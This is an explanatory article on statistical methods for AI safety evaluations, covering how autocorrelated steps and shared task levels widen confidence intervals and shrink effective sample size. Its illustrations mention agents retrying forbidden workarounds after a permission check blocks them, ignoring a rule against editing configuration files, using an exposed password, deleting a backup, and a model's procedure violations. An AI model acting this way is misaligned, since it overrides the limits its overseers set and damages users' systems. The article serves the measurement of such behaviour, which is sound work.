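# Statistical inference for AI safety evaluations when the steps of a transcript are dependent

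## What a safety evaluation measures and what its error bars promise

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI system does something harmful or forbidden. A developer or a government institute gives the system a limited number of problems, scores what it did and publishes a rate, often with error bars to show how far off the rate may be. The error bars are harder to calculate than the rate, because many of the systems now being tested act dozens of times in a row. A common shortcut is to count every action as a separate piece of evidence, but actions from the same run tend to resemble one another, so they can provide much less evidence than their number suggests. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) traces the remedies for this problem back to 1935 and through ecology, climate science and econometrics, but evaluators of AI systems have only begun to adopt them.

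### Agents, transcripts and scores

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of an agent as a language model joined to components that read its surroundings, components that act on them, and a memory. An agent can therefore delete a file, whereas a chatbot can only write about doing so.

The vocabulary for testing agents is fairly settled. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is one test problem with defined inputs and success criteria, a transcript (or trajectory) is the complete record of one attempt at it, and the outcome is the state of the world when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the transcript contains that claim, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

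A transcript is a sequence of steps. A step is one scored unit, either an agent's action or one turn of a conversation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a loop in which the model receives everything that has happened so far, responds, and gets back a result from its environment, which is added to the input for the next round.

Evaluators repeat runs because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 transcripts on 500 programming tasks, with ten runs per task for each combination of model and software. The score from a single run through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the model's random choices, did not eliminate this variation. Those models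 are older, and a current agent can be much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times out of five, and six tasks never.

The next step is to score the record. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 28 use fixed rules, 7 use a judge model (a second language model that reads the record and applies written criteria), 4 combine the two, and 1 relies on rubrics written by people. Rules are cheap and reproducible but brittle. Judge models can handle open-ended behaviour, but they add some randomness and need checking against people, who are slow and expensive. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the scoring sensibly. Rules decide the cases that the tool arguments or changed files can settle, and a judge model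 decides those that need interpretation, without seeing the agent's hidden reasoning or experimental condition.

Scorers make mistakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labelled 160 transcripts as safe or unsafe and agreed on 128. The judge model matched the agreed label in 109 of those 128. Such mistakes matter especially when unsafe behaviour is rare, since a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps will produce a 2% unsafe rate for a harmless agent. The standard errors below don't cover these mistakes, because they take the scores as given and measure only the variation from sampling.

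### Three quantities that go by similar names

Suppose an institute runs an agent 5 times on each of 40 tasks, and every run lasts 50 steps. That makes 200 transcripts and 10,000 steps. A scorer labels every step and flags 200 steps, or 2%, as unsafe. The numbers are invented, but the design is ordinary. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes that used 12 scenarios, with 10 runs per scenario for each model. One of the two set-ups had a limit of 60 steps, and each action was recorded as a distinct unit.

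The 2% is the share of steps that are unsafe, and it barely limits how many transcripts contain an unsafe step. If the 200 flags fall one to a transcript, all 200 transcripts contain one. If they all fall in four transcripts that were unsafe at every step, only 2% of transcripts do.

Baek and colleagues report a gap of this sort, though their small units are safety criteria (such as "no API keys were disclosed in any email") rather than steps. In one batch of runs, one model met 269 of the 318 criteria that applied (84.6%), but only 19 of the 52 completed runs (36.5%) met all of theirs. A reader who saw just one of these figures would get a very different view of the model. A total count of violations can also mislead when most of them are of one kind. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found 723 violations of procedure by an older Claude model, of which 449 were the same mundane breach of protocol,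 writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. That breach occurred in 128 of 140 transcripts.

Which share to report depends on the decision. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends step-level figures for debugging and for rules that must hold at every step. For release decisions in high-risk domains, it recommends transcript-level figures, because harm typically occurs at the level of a whole episode, such as a completed workflow or a stretch of driving. It advises reporting both. In practice, evaluators often compute both figures from one set of labels. For example, *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) uses a judge model to label each step 0 or 1 for risk, then checks whether any step in the run shows a verifiable danger.

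Evaluators also have to decide which criteria to count in the denominator. Baek and colleagues excluded criteria whose triggering action never took place, since an agent that sends no email cannot leak anything in it. For one model in one batch, this removed 67 of 350 criteria. The exclusion keeps an agent that is too clumsy to reach the dangerous part of a task from looking careful, but its safety rate is then based on the few criteria that remain, so they also report how many they excluded.

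An evaluation can also measure association, which is how closely a score computed on each step goes together with a label on the same step. For example, a developer may want to know whether a monitor's suspicion score rises on the steps that people call unsafe. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Schessl studied this quantity in 202 conversations, correlating turn-level metrics with labels for manipulative behaviour. A correlation does not measure how often an agent is unsafe. It can be high where unsafe steps are rare and near zero where they are common, so evidence that a monitor works is not evidence that the agent is safe, or vice versa. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) states the general requirement that the unit and the definition of the outcome match the claim.

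### From a rate to an interval

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated evaluations, or loosely, the size of a typical miss. For an average of n independent scores, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the textbook formula: the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. When every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of them are 1, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). In the example,

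√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Here that is 2% ± 0.27 percentage points, or about 1.7% to 2.3%. We call this the pooled interval because it pools all 10,000 steps in one table.

The formula rests on independence, and it helps to see exactly where. Write s₁, …, sₙ for the scores and s̄ for their average. The variance of a sum contains a term for every score and a term for every pair of scores, so

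Var(s̄) = (1/n²) × [sum of all Var(sᵢ) + sum of all Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) with i ≠ j].

The covariance Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) is positive when a flag on one step makes a flag on the other more likely. If the steps are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum vanishes. If each step also has the same chance p of a flag, the first sum is n × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error above. (The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which in its ordinary form assumes independent draws as well.)

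With 10,000 steps, the variance formula has 10,000 variance terms and 99,990,000 covariance terms, and only the covariance terms vanish when the steps are independent. There are so many covariances that they can matter even if each one is small. An average correlation of 0.0001 over all pairs would double the variance. In an appendix, Miller splits the variance the same way and keeps the covariance terms for questions that come in related groups.

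The "95%" in a 95% interval describes how the procedure performs over many repetitions. The share of intervals that contain the true value is the procedure's coverage, so a procedure with 95% coverage misses the true value about 50 times in 1,000 repetitions of an evaluation. Real coverage can fall short of the stated level even when the data are perfectly independent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that with 100 independent questions the usual 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5%, which is 75 misses in 1,000. The usual formula also gives a standard error of zero when an agent has no flagged steps, which wrongly implies that a clean record over 100 questions proves the agent can never fail. These problems come from small samples, and ten thousand steps would fix most of them if those steps carried as much information as ten thousand independent ones.

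A p-value is the probability, if a hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the hypothesized value as the observed one. If the hypothesis is that the agent's true rate is 2.3%, the standard error is √(0.023 × 0.977 / 10,000), or 0.15 percentage points. The observed 2% is therefore 2.0 standard errors below the hypothesized rate, and p is about 0.045.

Analysts commonly call a result significant when p is below 0.05. This rule sets the test's false-positive rate, the share of tests that come out significant when there is no real effect, at 5%. Schessl ran 113 tests of a metric against a label, so about 6 (113 × 0.05) would be expected to come out significant even if none of the associations were real. A monitor's per-step false-positive rate, by contrast, is the share of harmless steps that it flags.

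For a correlation, the usual test statistic is t = r√((n − 2)/(1 − r²)). In Schessl's worked example, r = 0.15 over 200 turns gives t = 2.13 and p = 0.034. With the 10,000 pooled steps of the running example, r = 0.02 gives t = 2.0 and p of about 0.045, although a score with that correlation accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in the label. The test uses the number of rows in the table as n, which assumes that the rows are independent.

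### The population behind an interval

An interval makes sense only as a statement about something larger than the data. If only the 10,000 scored steps mattered, the unsafe share would be exactly 2%, with no uncertainty. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports rates for phone-using agents on 684 safety-critical moments and 7,168 steps. It omits error bars for each model on the grounds that the rates are exact measurements on fixed sets. That is coherent as long as nobody reads the rates as forecasts for other phones and other screens.

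Most readers of a safety evaluation want a forecast. Miller's framing, which is the usual one, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a super-population, an unseen and infinite collection of questions that might have been asked. The goal is then to estimate the average over that collection. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish this generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions at hand. NIST, the US standards agency that published their report, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

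The error bars depend heavily on which question the evaluation is meant to answer. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 87.2% of 250 runs on 50 tasks. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points if we want to know how it would do on another round of the same tasks, because the agent does nearly the same thing every time. That figure is rough, since only two tasks had mixed results. The standard error rises to about 4.6 points if we want to know how it would do on tasks of this kind in general, because then the variation between tasks matters. Pooling all 250 runs as independent gives 2.1 points, which is too large for the first question and too small for the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, using 99 programming problems and five runs of each. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide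 as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

Ye (2026) argues in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that the fixed set is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, for instance when two models face the same published problems. A repeat would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty add no noise. The argument is sound but seldom fits a safety decision, because whoever approves an agent wants to know how it will behave on the jobs it gets after approval, and few of those will be among the 40 in the test.

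In the running example, the population consists of tasks, each with its own possible runs and their steps. The pooled interval of 1.7% to 2.3% comes from a formula for 10,000 independent draws from a single pool of steps. Later sections examine whether to believe that interval.

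## Why steps in one transcript resemble each other, and how to measure it

The pooled interval assumes that flags on different steps are independent. This assumption can fail in several ways. First, unsafe behavior can persist from one step to the next and fade with distance. An agent that tries a forbidden workaround after a permission check blocks it may well try a variant at the next step, but twenty steps later it has moved on. Second, all the steps of a transcript can share a level of risk. If the agent decides at the outset to ignore a rule against editing configuration files, every later step carries the same raised risk, and step 3 resembles step 48 as much as it resembles step 4. Third, the task itself can tempt the agent, for example when the quickest way to finish is to use a password left in plain view. All five runs of that task will tend to contain more unsafe steps than runs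 of a harmless task, even though the runs have no contact with each other.

A simple model separates the three. Write the score at step t of run j on task i as

score = μ + aᵢ + bᵢⱼ + wᵢⱼₜ,

where μ is the overall average, a belongs to the task, b to the transcript and w to the step. If the parts are unrelated and have variances A, B and W, two steps of one transcript that lie h steps apart have the correlation

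(A + B + W × ρₕ) / (A + B + W),

where ρₕ is the correlation between values of w that lie h steps apart. Two steps from different runs of one task have the correlation A/(A + B + W), and steps from different tasks have none.

In the running example (40 tasks, 5 runs each, 50 steps per run), 490,000 of the covariance terms link steps of the same transcript, including 19,600 that link neighbouring steps. Another 2,000,000 link steps from different runs of the same task. A weak correlation among all the steps of a task can therefore matter more than a strong correlation limited to steps one or two apart.

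### Measuring persistence

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. At lag 1, it compares each step with the one just before it. For a transcript with scores y₁, …, y_T and average ȳ, Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give the usual estimator:

r₁ = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₊₁ − ȳ) / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²,

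with T − 1 products on top and T squares below. It is positive when high scores tend to follow high scores and negative when scores tend to alternate.

The standard model of persistence is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1):

yₜ = μ + φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ.

Each step's distance from the average is φ times the previous step's distance, plus fresh noise e. The autocorrelation is then φ at lag 1, φ² at lag 2 and φʰ at lag h. At lag 10, it is 0.001 if φ = 0.5 and 0.35 if φ = 0.9.

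The lag-1 autocorrelation determines the autocorrelations at longer lags only if the assumed model holds. In simulations, Schessl generated yes/no labels with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9 in two ways. The autocorrelation at lag 10 was 0.35 when each label depended only on the one before it, and 0.69 when each label recorded whether a hidden AR(1) series was above a threshold.

### Where persistence comes from

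A language model writes each step after reading what came before, so its own earlier mistakes are part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether this leads to further mistakes. On each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number in a dictionary in the prompt, and added that number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Because the researchers set the history themselves, differences in difficulty between transcripts can't explain the effect.

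Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason before they act, so this source of persistence may be weaker now. But the experiment tested arithmetic errors. If an agent has written down a plan to get around a permission check, the plan is meant to guide its later steps, and reasoning could make the agent follow it more closely.

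Success rates on long tasks are weaker evidence of persistence. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analysed 23,392 runs of ten models and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most models, success fell more steeply than it would if every step had the same, independent chance of failure. The paper takes this as a sign that agents persist in early errors. We think persistence would make the fall less steep, because concentrating the same number of failures in fewer runs leaves more runs with none, as when all 200 flags fell in four transcripts. A steeper fall suggests instead that longer tasks have a higher chance of failure per step.

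In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found such a rise under controlled conditions, using chains of calculations in which the short version was the first half of the long one. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Further tests suggested that longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the main reason.

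Irreversible failures can produce either no persistence or a great deal of it, depending on what the scorer flags. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent's first "claim" ends its run, which otherwise stops after 20 steps. Each transcript contains at most one such event, so it is natural to study the time until it happens. Suppose instead that an agent deletes a backup at step 26 of 50 and carries on. A scorer that flags the deletion produces one flag. A scorer that flags every step at which the backup is missing produces 25 zeros followed by 25 ones. Of the 49 neighbouring pairs, 48 match and one differs, so r₁ = (48 − 1)/50 = 0.94.

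Some scores are autocorrelated because of how they are computed, even if the underlying scores are independent. A rolling mean over the last W steps shares W − 1 of its W values with the previous mean, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is (W − 1)/W, which is 0.80 for a window of 5 steps and 0.95 for a window of 20. An exponentially weighted average, which gives the newest score a weight α and the old average a weight 1 − α, has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − α. The lag-1 autocorrelation of a cumulative sum approaches 1 as the transcript gets longer. First differences (each score minus the one before) have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.5, because every score is added in one difference and subtracted in the next. Schessl smoothed one per-turn score with α = 0.3, and its autocorrelation rose from 0.09 to 0.65.

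A judge that sees its own earlier verdicts can add to the persistence in the scores. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested GPT-4.1 on 222 items from a compliance system, all of which an earlier classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label in 65.8% of cases when it did not see the classifier's label and in 81.5% when it did. In a second experiment, with 20 fixed texts, seven of eight judge models gave lower scores on average when the prompt reported a low earlier score, even though the researchers had drawn that score at random. In both experiments the earlier verdict concerned the same item, so neither measures how strongly a judge's verdict on one step affects its verdict on the next. An evaluator can measure this by having the judge score a sample of steps twice, with and without its earlier verdicts.

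### Measuring a shared level

The intraclass correlation is the share of total variation that members of a group have in common. In the model above, it is (A + B)/(A + B + W) for steps in the same transcript and A/(A + B + W) for steps in different transcripts of the same task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies the same idea to whole runs, dividing the variance between tasks by the sum of the variances between and within tasks. For GPT-6 Astra in *cua-speedrun*, only two of the 50 tasks had mixed results, so the variance among runs of the same task averages 0.008 when each run is scored 0 or 1. The variance between tasks is about 0.106 after subtracting the contribution of run-to-run noise. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.106/(0.106 + 0.008), or 0.93.

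*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* treats a high value as a sign of reliability, since it means that the agent behaves consistently. It also means that runs two to five added almost no information about how the agent will perform on new tasks.

A cruder check is to count the tasks on which all five runs had the same result. If every run had an independent 87.2% chance of success, this would have happened on about half of the 50 tasks, but it happened on 48. Zhao cites a similar count by Nguyen and Fithian, who used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When an agent repeated a task, its results were all the same 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

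For transcripts of unequal length, Schessl uses a between-transcript share. This is the squared distance between each transcript's average and the overall average, weighted by the transcript's number of steps, summed over transcripts, and divided by the total squared variation of all steps. Unlike a properly estimated intraclass correlation, this share is not zero when steps are independent, because transcript averages also differ by chance. With k transcripts and n steps, chance alone gives a share of about (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 2% in the running example and would be about 20% if each transcript had only five steps.

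### Measurements on real conversations

The most detailed measurements come from Schessl, who computed 66 metrics on 202 conversations between four German-speaking users and four chatbot platforms. The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs (a user's message and the reply), with a median of 35 pairs per conversation and a range of 5 to 507. Schessl averaged each metric's lag-1 autocorrelation over the conversations. The averages run from −0.393, for the turn-to-turn change in a text-compression measure, to 0.922, for a cumulative score.

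How the measures are constructed explains much of that range. Cumulative scores average 0.91 and rolling scores 0.71. Measures of wording and structure average 0.38, and measures of how far the text's meaning moves from one turn to the next average 0.17. The measures are grouped partly by theme, so those in the same group can differ a lot.

Schessl computed 12 standard metrics on three public collections of human conversations to see whether the ordering holds elsewhere. The collections are DailyDialog and MELD, whose dialogues average 11 and 12 utterances, and Switchboard, whose telephone calls average over 100. The table compares the results with the values that long series of independent scores would give.

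| Construction | If scores were independent | DailyDialog | MELD | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | near 1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rolling mean, 20 turns | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Rolling mean, 5 turns | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 1 − α | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Cumulative mean | near 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Per-turn scores | 0 | −0.14 to −0.05 | −0.08 to −0.06 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
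| First differences | −0.50 | −0.48 | −0.44 | −0.58 |

The order is roughly the same in all three. The values from the long telephone calls are fairly close to the theoretical ones, while those from the short dialogues are well below them for every cumulative or smoothed score. One reason is that a 20-turn window never fills in an 11-turn dialogue. Another is a bias in the estimator, which we discuss below.

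The labels in the chatbot corpus persist too. The main label, which marks manipulative replies, has a median lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.35, and the other two have medians of 0.31 and 0.16. Some of this persistence may come from the judge model, which was given a summary of the whole conversation and, after the first batch of 30 turns, its own last five rows of annotations. Schessl looked for jumps in the labels at recorded batch boundaries, but the results were mixed and could not show how much of the persistence came from the judge and how much from the behaviour. Labels can also persist without a model judge. In AnnoMI, a collection of counselling demonstrations annotated by human experts, the three labels Schessl tested had average lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.21, 0.14 and 0.03.

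Conversations also differ in their average level, and 40.3% of the variation in the manipulation label lies between conversations. If turns were independent, chance would give about 1.7%, and Schessl calculates that AR(1) persistence of 0.35 would raise this only to 3.5%. Most of the 40.3% must come from something else, such as persistence that lasts much longer than the lag-1 value suggests, or real differences between users and topics. Differences between conversations also affect correlations. One cumulative score had a correlation of 0.186 with the label across all turns, but only 0.024 after Schessl subtracted each conversation's averages from both.

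These numbers may not carry over to other evaluations, because one of the four users contributed 79.1% of the turn pairs and all of the data come from chats rather than from agents using tools. Schessl cites one measurement on agents, from a study of unsafe stock recommendations by Wu and colleagues, which found an average lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.099 for its drift measure, with values up to 0.58. Results also differ in the public corpora, where labels have lag-1 autocorrelations near zero or below and nearly all pooled findings survived correction, compared with about half in the chatbot corpus. The ordering by construction should generalise because it follows largely from arithmetic, but the persistence of labels has to be measured for each evaluation.

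### Dependent text, independent flags

Flags can be independent even when the text of the steps is dependent. For example, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of an unsafe act at every step, whatever happened before. Its text is dependent, because it edits the file it has just opened and then tests the edit. But a flag on step 49 doesn't change the probability of a flag on step 50, so every covariance between flags is zero and the pooled interval is correct.

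Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model of this kind for task failure. In it, the hazard (the chance of failing at a given moment if the agent has not failed yet) is constant. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the usual evidence, success rates on tasks of different lengths, cannot establish this. If some tasks are riskier than others, the combined hazard declines even when each task's own hazard is constant, because the agent fails the risky tasks early and the safe ones remain.

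The same mixture makes the pooled interval too narrow. Suppose half of the 40 tasks have a 0.1% chance of an unsafe act per step and the other half 3.9%. The average is still 2%, and flags are still independent within any one task. Across the whole evaluation, though, a flag makes it more likely that the task is one of the risky ones. The correlation between two steps of the same task is the variance of the chances divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.019²/0.0196, or 0.018. It is the same whether the steps are neighbours or come from different runs of the task. This small correlation matters because it applies to 62,250 covariance terms in each task.

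Lag-1 autocorrelation (r₁) misses differences in level between transcripts because it measures each step against its own transcript's average. An evaluator who reports only r₁ can therefore miss most of the dependence. If all 200 flags fall in four transcripts that are unsafe throughout, no transcript contains any variation, so r₁ is undefined in all 200 transcripts, while the between-transcript share is 100%. The effect is milder in AnnoMI, a real dataset where simple per-utterance measures have lag-1 values near zero. When Schessl treated whole recordings instead of single utterances as the independent units, the confidence intervals for these measures' correlations with the labels were 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide.

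### When pooling is too cautious

With negative autocorrelation, high and low scores tend to alternate and partly cancel, so their average is more precise than the pooled formula suggests. Suppose every flagged step triggers a reminder that always makes the next step safe. If the agent is unsafe at 40% of steps, the flags have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.67, and the pooled interval is much too wide. If it is unsafe at 2% of steps, the autocorrelation is only −0.02, because the step after a flag would almost always have been safe anyway. In general, the lag-1 autocorrelation of a yes/no flag with a rate p below one half cannot go below −p/(1 − p). Rare unsafe acts therefore cannot alternate strongly, but common labels and continuous scores can. In DailyDialog, for example, the label for questions has a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.35, since people tend to answer a question rather than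 ask another.

The error in a pooled test of association between a metric and a label depends on the product of their autocorrelations. The test is too conservative when the metric alternates and the label persists, but too lenient when both alternate. Of Schessl's 113 tests, 18 used an alternating metric. None of the 113 became significant after correction, partly because the procedure also accounted for differences between conversations.

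### Why short transcripts hide persistence

Estimates of autocorrelation from short transcripts are too low on average. The estimator subtracts the transcript's own average from each score, and the resulting deviations must sum to zero. If one score is above that average, the others must on balance be below it, which creates a slight negative correlation even among independent steps. The bias is worse when scores are persistent, because every score in a short transcript can then be above the true average, and subtracting the transcript's own average removes this shared deviation.

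Krone and colleagues give the approximate bias as −(1 + 4φ)/T. With φ = 0.5, the expected estimate is about 0.44 from 50 steps but only 0.20 from 10 steps. With φ = 0.9 and six steps, the formula gives a bias of −0.77, and an earlier simulation they cite found −0.73, so a very persistent series this short looks almost independent. They also cite a traditional recommendation of at least 50 observations. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) confirms that the bias comes from having to estimate the average, is larger for more persistent series and becomes negligible in long ones.

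The effect shows up in real data. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* re-analysed 190 published series of measurements taken before and after an intervention. A common method gave a median autocorrelation of 0.04 over all series but 0.19 among those with at least 100 points. Restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for the average being estimated, gave 0.20 and 0.23, so most of the gap seems to come from the estimator rather than from longer series being more persistent.

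Schessl's figures are probably too low for the same reason. In simulated conversations with the same lengths as the real ones, the average estimate was 0.41 when the true lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.5, and 0.78 when it was 0.95. Schessl also counts a metric as having zero autocorrelation in any conversation where it never varies or has fewer than four usable values, which can lower the average further. Labels that never vary within a conversation drop out of the estimate instead of counting as zero. When unsafe acts are rare, this removes most transcripts, and the estimate describes only the few that contain both safe and unsafe steps.

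Bias corrections help when the correlation between steps fades within the transcript. If it lasts longer, a 50-step transcript is too short to distinguish a slow drift from a level that all its steps share, because both leave the whole transcript above or below the average of the other transcripts.

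## Effective sample size: how much dependent steps are worth

Dependence between steps changes the correct width of a confidence interval by a factor we can calculate. The design effect is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the observations were independent. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. With a design effect of 4, for example, 10,000 steps give the same precision as 2,500 independent ones.

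The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles the width of the interval. A small design effect widens it only a little. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a design effect of 1.5, which makes an interval about 22.5% wider.

### Persistence from step to step

Take one transcript of T steps, where each score has variance σ² and scores h steps apart have correlation ρₕ. In the earlier formula for the variance of an average, T − h pairs lie h steps apart, and each appears twice, once in each order. Therefore

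Var(ȳ) = (σ²/T) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − h/T) ρₕ], summing over h = 1, …, T − 1.

Independent steps would give σ²/T, so the bracket is the design effect.

Under the AR(1) model, ρₕ = φʰ. If the transcript is long, 1 − h/T is close to 1 at every lag where φʰ is large enough to matter. The sum is then close to the geometric series φ + φ² + φ³ + …, which equals φ/(1 − φ), and the design effect becomes

1 + 2φ/(1 − φ) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

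Replacing φ with its estimate r gives the usual approximation for the effective sample size, n(1 − r)/(1 + r). The approximation also holds for pooled transcripts if they are independent of each other, because steps from different transcripts then have no covariance.

The design effect rises steeply as r approaches 1, from 1.2 at r = 0.1 to 3 at r = 0.5, 9 at r = 0.8 and 39 at r = 0.95. Schessl uses this formula to calculate that a conversation of 500 turns with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.94 is worth only about 15 independent turns.

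The approximation overstates the design effect in short transcripts. For φ = 0.6, it gives 4, which is close enough to the exact sum of 3.85 over 50 steps. For φ = 0.9, it gives 19, compared with an exact sum of 15.4 over the same number of steps. For a transcript of only six steps with φ = 0.9, the approximation gives an effective sample size of 0.3, which is impossible because even six identical scores are worth one independent step. The exact sum gives an effective sample size of 1.2. Schessl avoids this problem by never letting the effective sample size fall below the number of conversations, but calls that a convention rather than a theoretical bound.

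### Levels shared by a whole group

Now suppose that every two steps in a group of m have the same correlation ρ, however far apart they are. Each step has m − 1 partners, and each partner adds ρ to the bracket, so the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish popularised this formula in 1965. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so survey researchers who interview several people in each of a few villages have the same problem as evaluators who run an agent several times on each of a few tasks.

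Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size, because the formula multiplies it by the group size minus one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers attack prompts that are paraphrases of a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

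The formula also implies a limit to what repetition can achieve. The m members of one group are worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent observations, which approaches 1/ρ as m grows. If runs of the same task have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a million runs of that task are worth no more than two runs of different tasks. With endless runs of one task, we would learn the agent's exact rate on it, but that rate is only one draw from the population of tasks.

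Persistence does not cap the effective sample size as a shared level does. If persistence with φ = 0.6 is the only source of dependence, lengthening a transcript from 50 steps to 500 raises the effective sample size from 13 to 125. If the steps instead share a level with ρ = 0.1, the same extension raises it only from 8.5 to 9.8. An evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of dependence is present before choosing longer runs.

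### The running example, corrected

Suppose that, in the running example of 40 tasks with 5 runs of 50 steps each, 5% of the variance in the flags lies between tasks and 10% between transcripts of the same task. The other 85% varies from step to step, with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6. The task part takes 40 independent values, so it contributes 0.05σ²/40 to the variance of the overall rate. The transcript part contributes 0.10σ²/200, and the step part contributes 0.85σ² × 3.85/10,000. Each part's share of the design effect is its contribution divided by σ²/10,000, the variance under independence.

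| Part of the variation | Share of variance | Multiplied by | Contribution to the design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 5% | 250 steps per task | 12.5 |
| Between transcripts of a task | 10% | 50 steps per transcript | 5.0 |
| From step to step | 85% | 3.85 for persistence | 3.3 |
| Total | 100% | | 20.8 |

With a design effect of about 21, the 10,000 steps are worth about 480 independent ones. The standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/480), or 0.64 percentage points, instead of 0.14. The interval runs from about 0.75% to 3.25%, compared with 1.7% to 2.3% for the pooled interval.

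Most of the correction comes from the two small shares. If persistence were the only dependence, the design effect would be about 3.9 and the interval about 1.5% to 2.5%. With the shared levels but no persistence, the design effect would still be 18. An evaluator who corrects only for the lag-1 autocorrelation will therefore publish an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

The shares are invented, like the rest of the example, but they are modest. About 5% of the variance lies between tasks if 12 of the 40 tasks have an unsafe rate of 6.7% and the other 28 have a rate of zero. The earlier mixture of tasks with a 0.1% and a 3.9% chance of an unsafe act per step has an even smaller share of its variance between tasks, and its design effect is 5.6.

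The result depends heavily on the share of variance between tasks. Lowering that share from 5% to 2%, with the step part making up the difference, reduces the design effect to 13 and gives an interval of 1.0% to 3.0%. Raising it to 10% increases the design effect to 33 and gives an interval of 0.4% to 3.6%. With 40 tasks, an evaluator may not be able to tell which of these shares is right.

The interval also depends on which tasks the institute wants to draw conclusions about. If it cares only about these 40 tasks, the task part drops out, the design effect falls to about 8, and the interval becomes 1.2% to 2.8%.

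The breakdown also shows that the next round of testing would gain more from new tasks than from more runs of the same ones. However many times the institute reran the same 40 tasks, the steps would never be worth more than 40/0.05 = 800 independent steps. If it had instead used the same 10,000 steps to run 200 different tasks once each, those steps would have been worth about 930 independent ones, and the interval would have been 1.1% to 2.9%.

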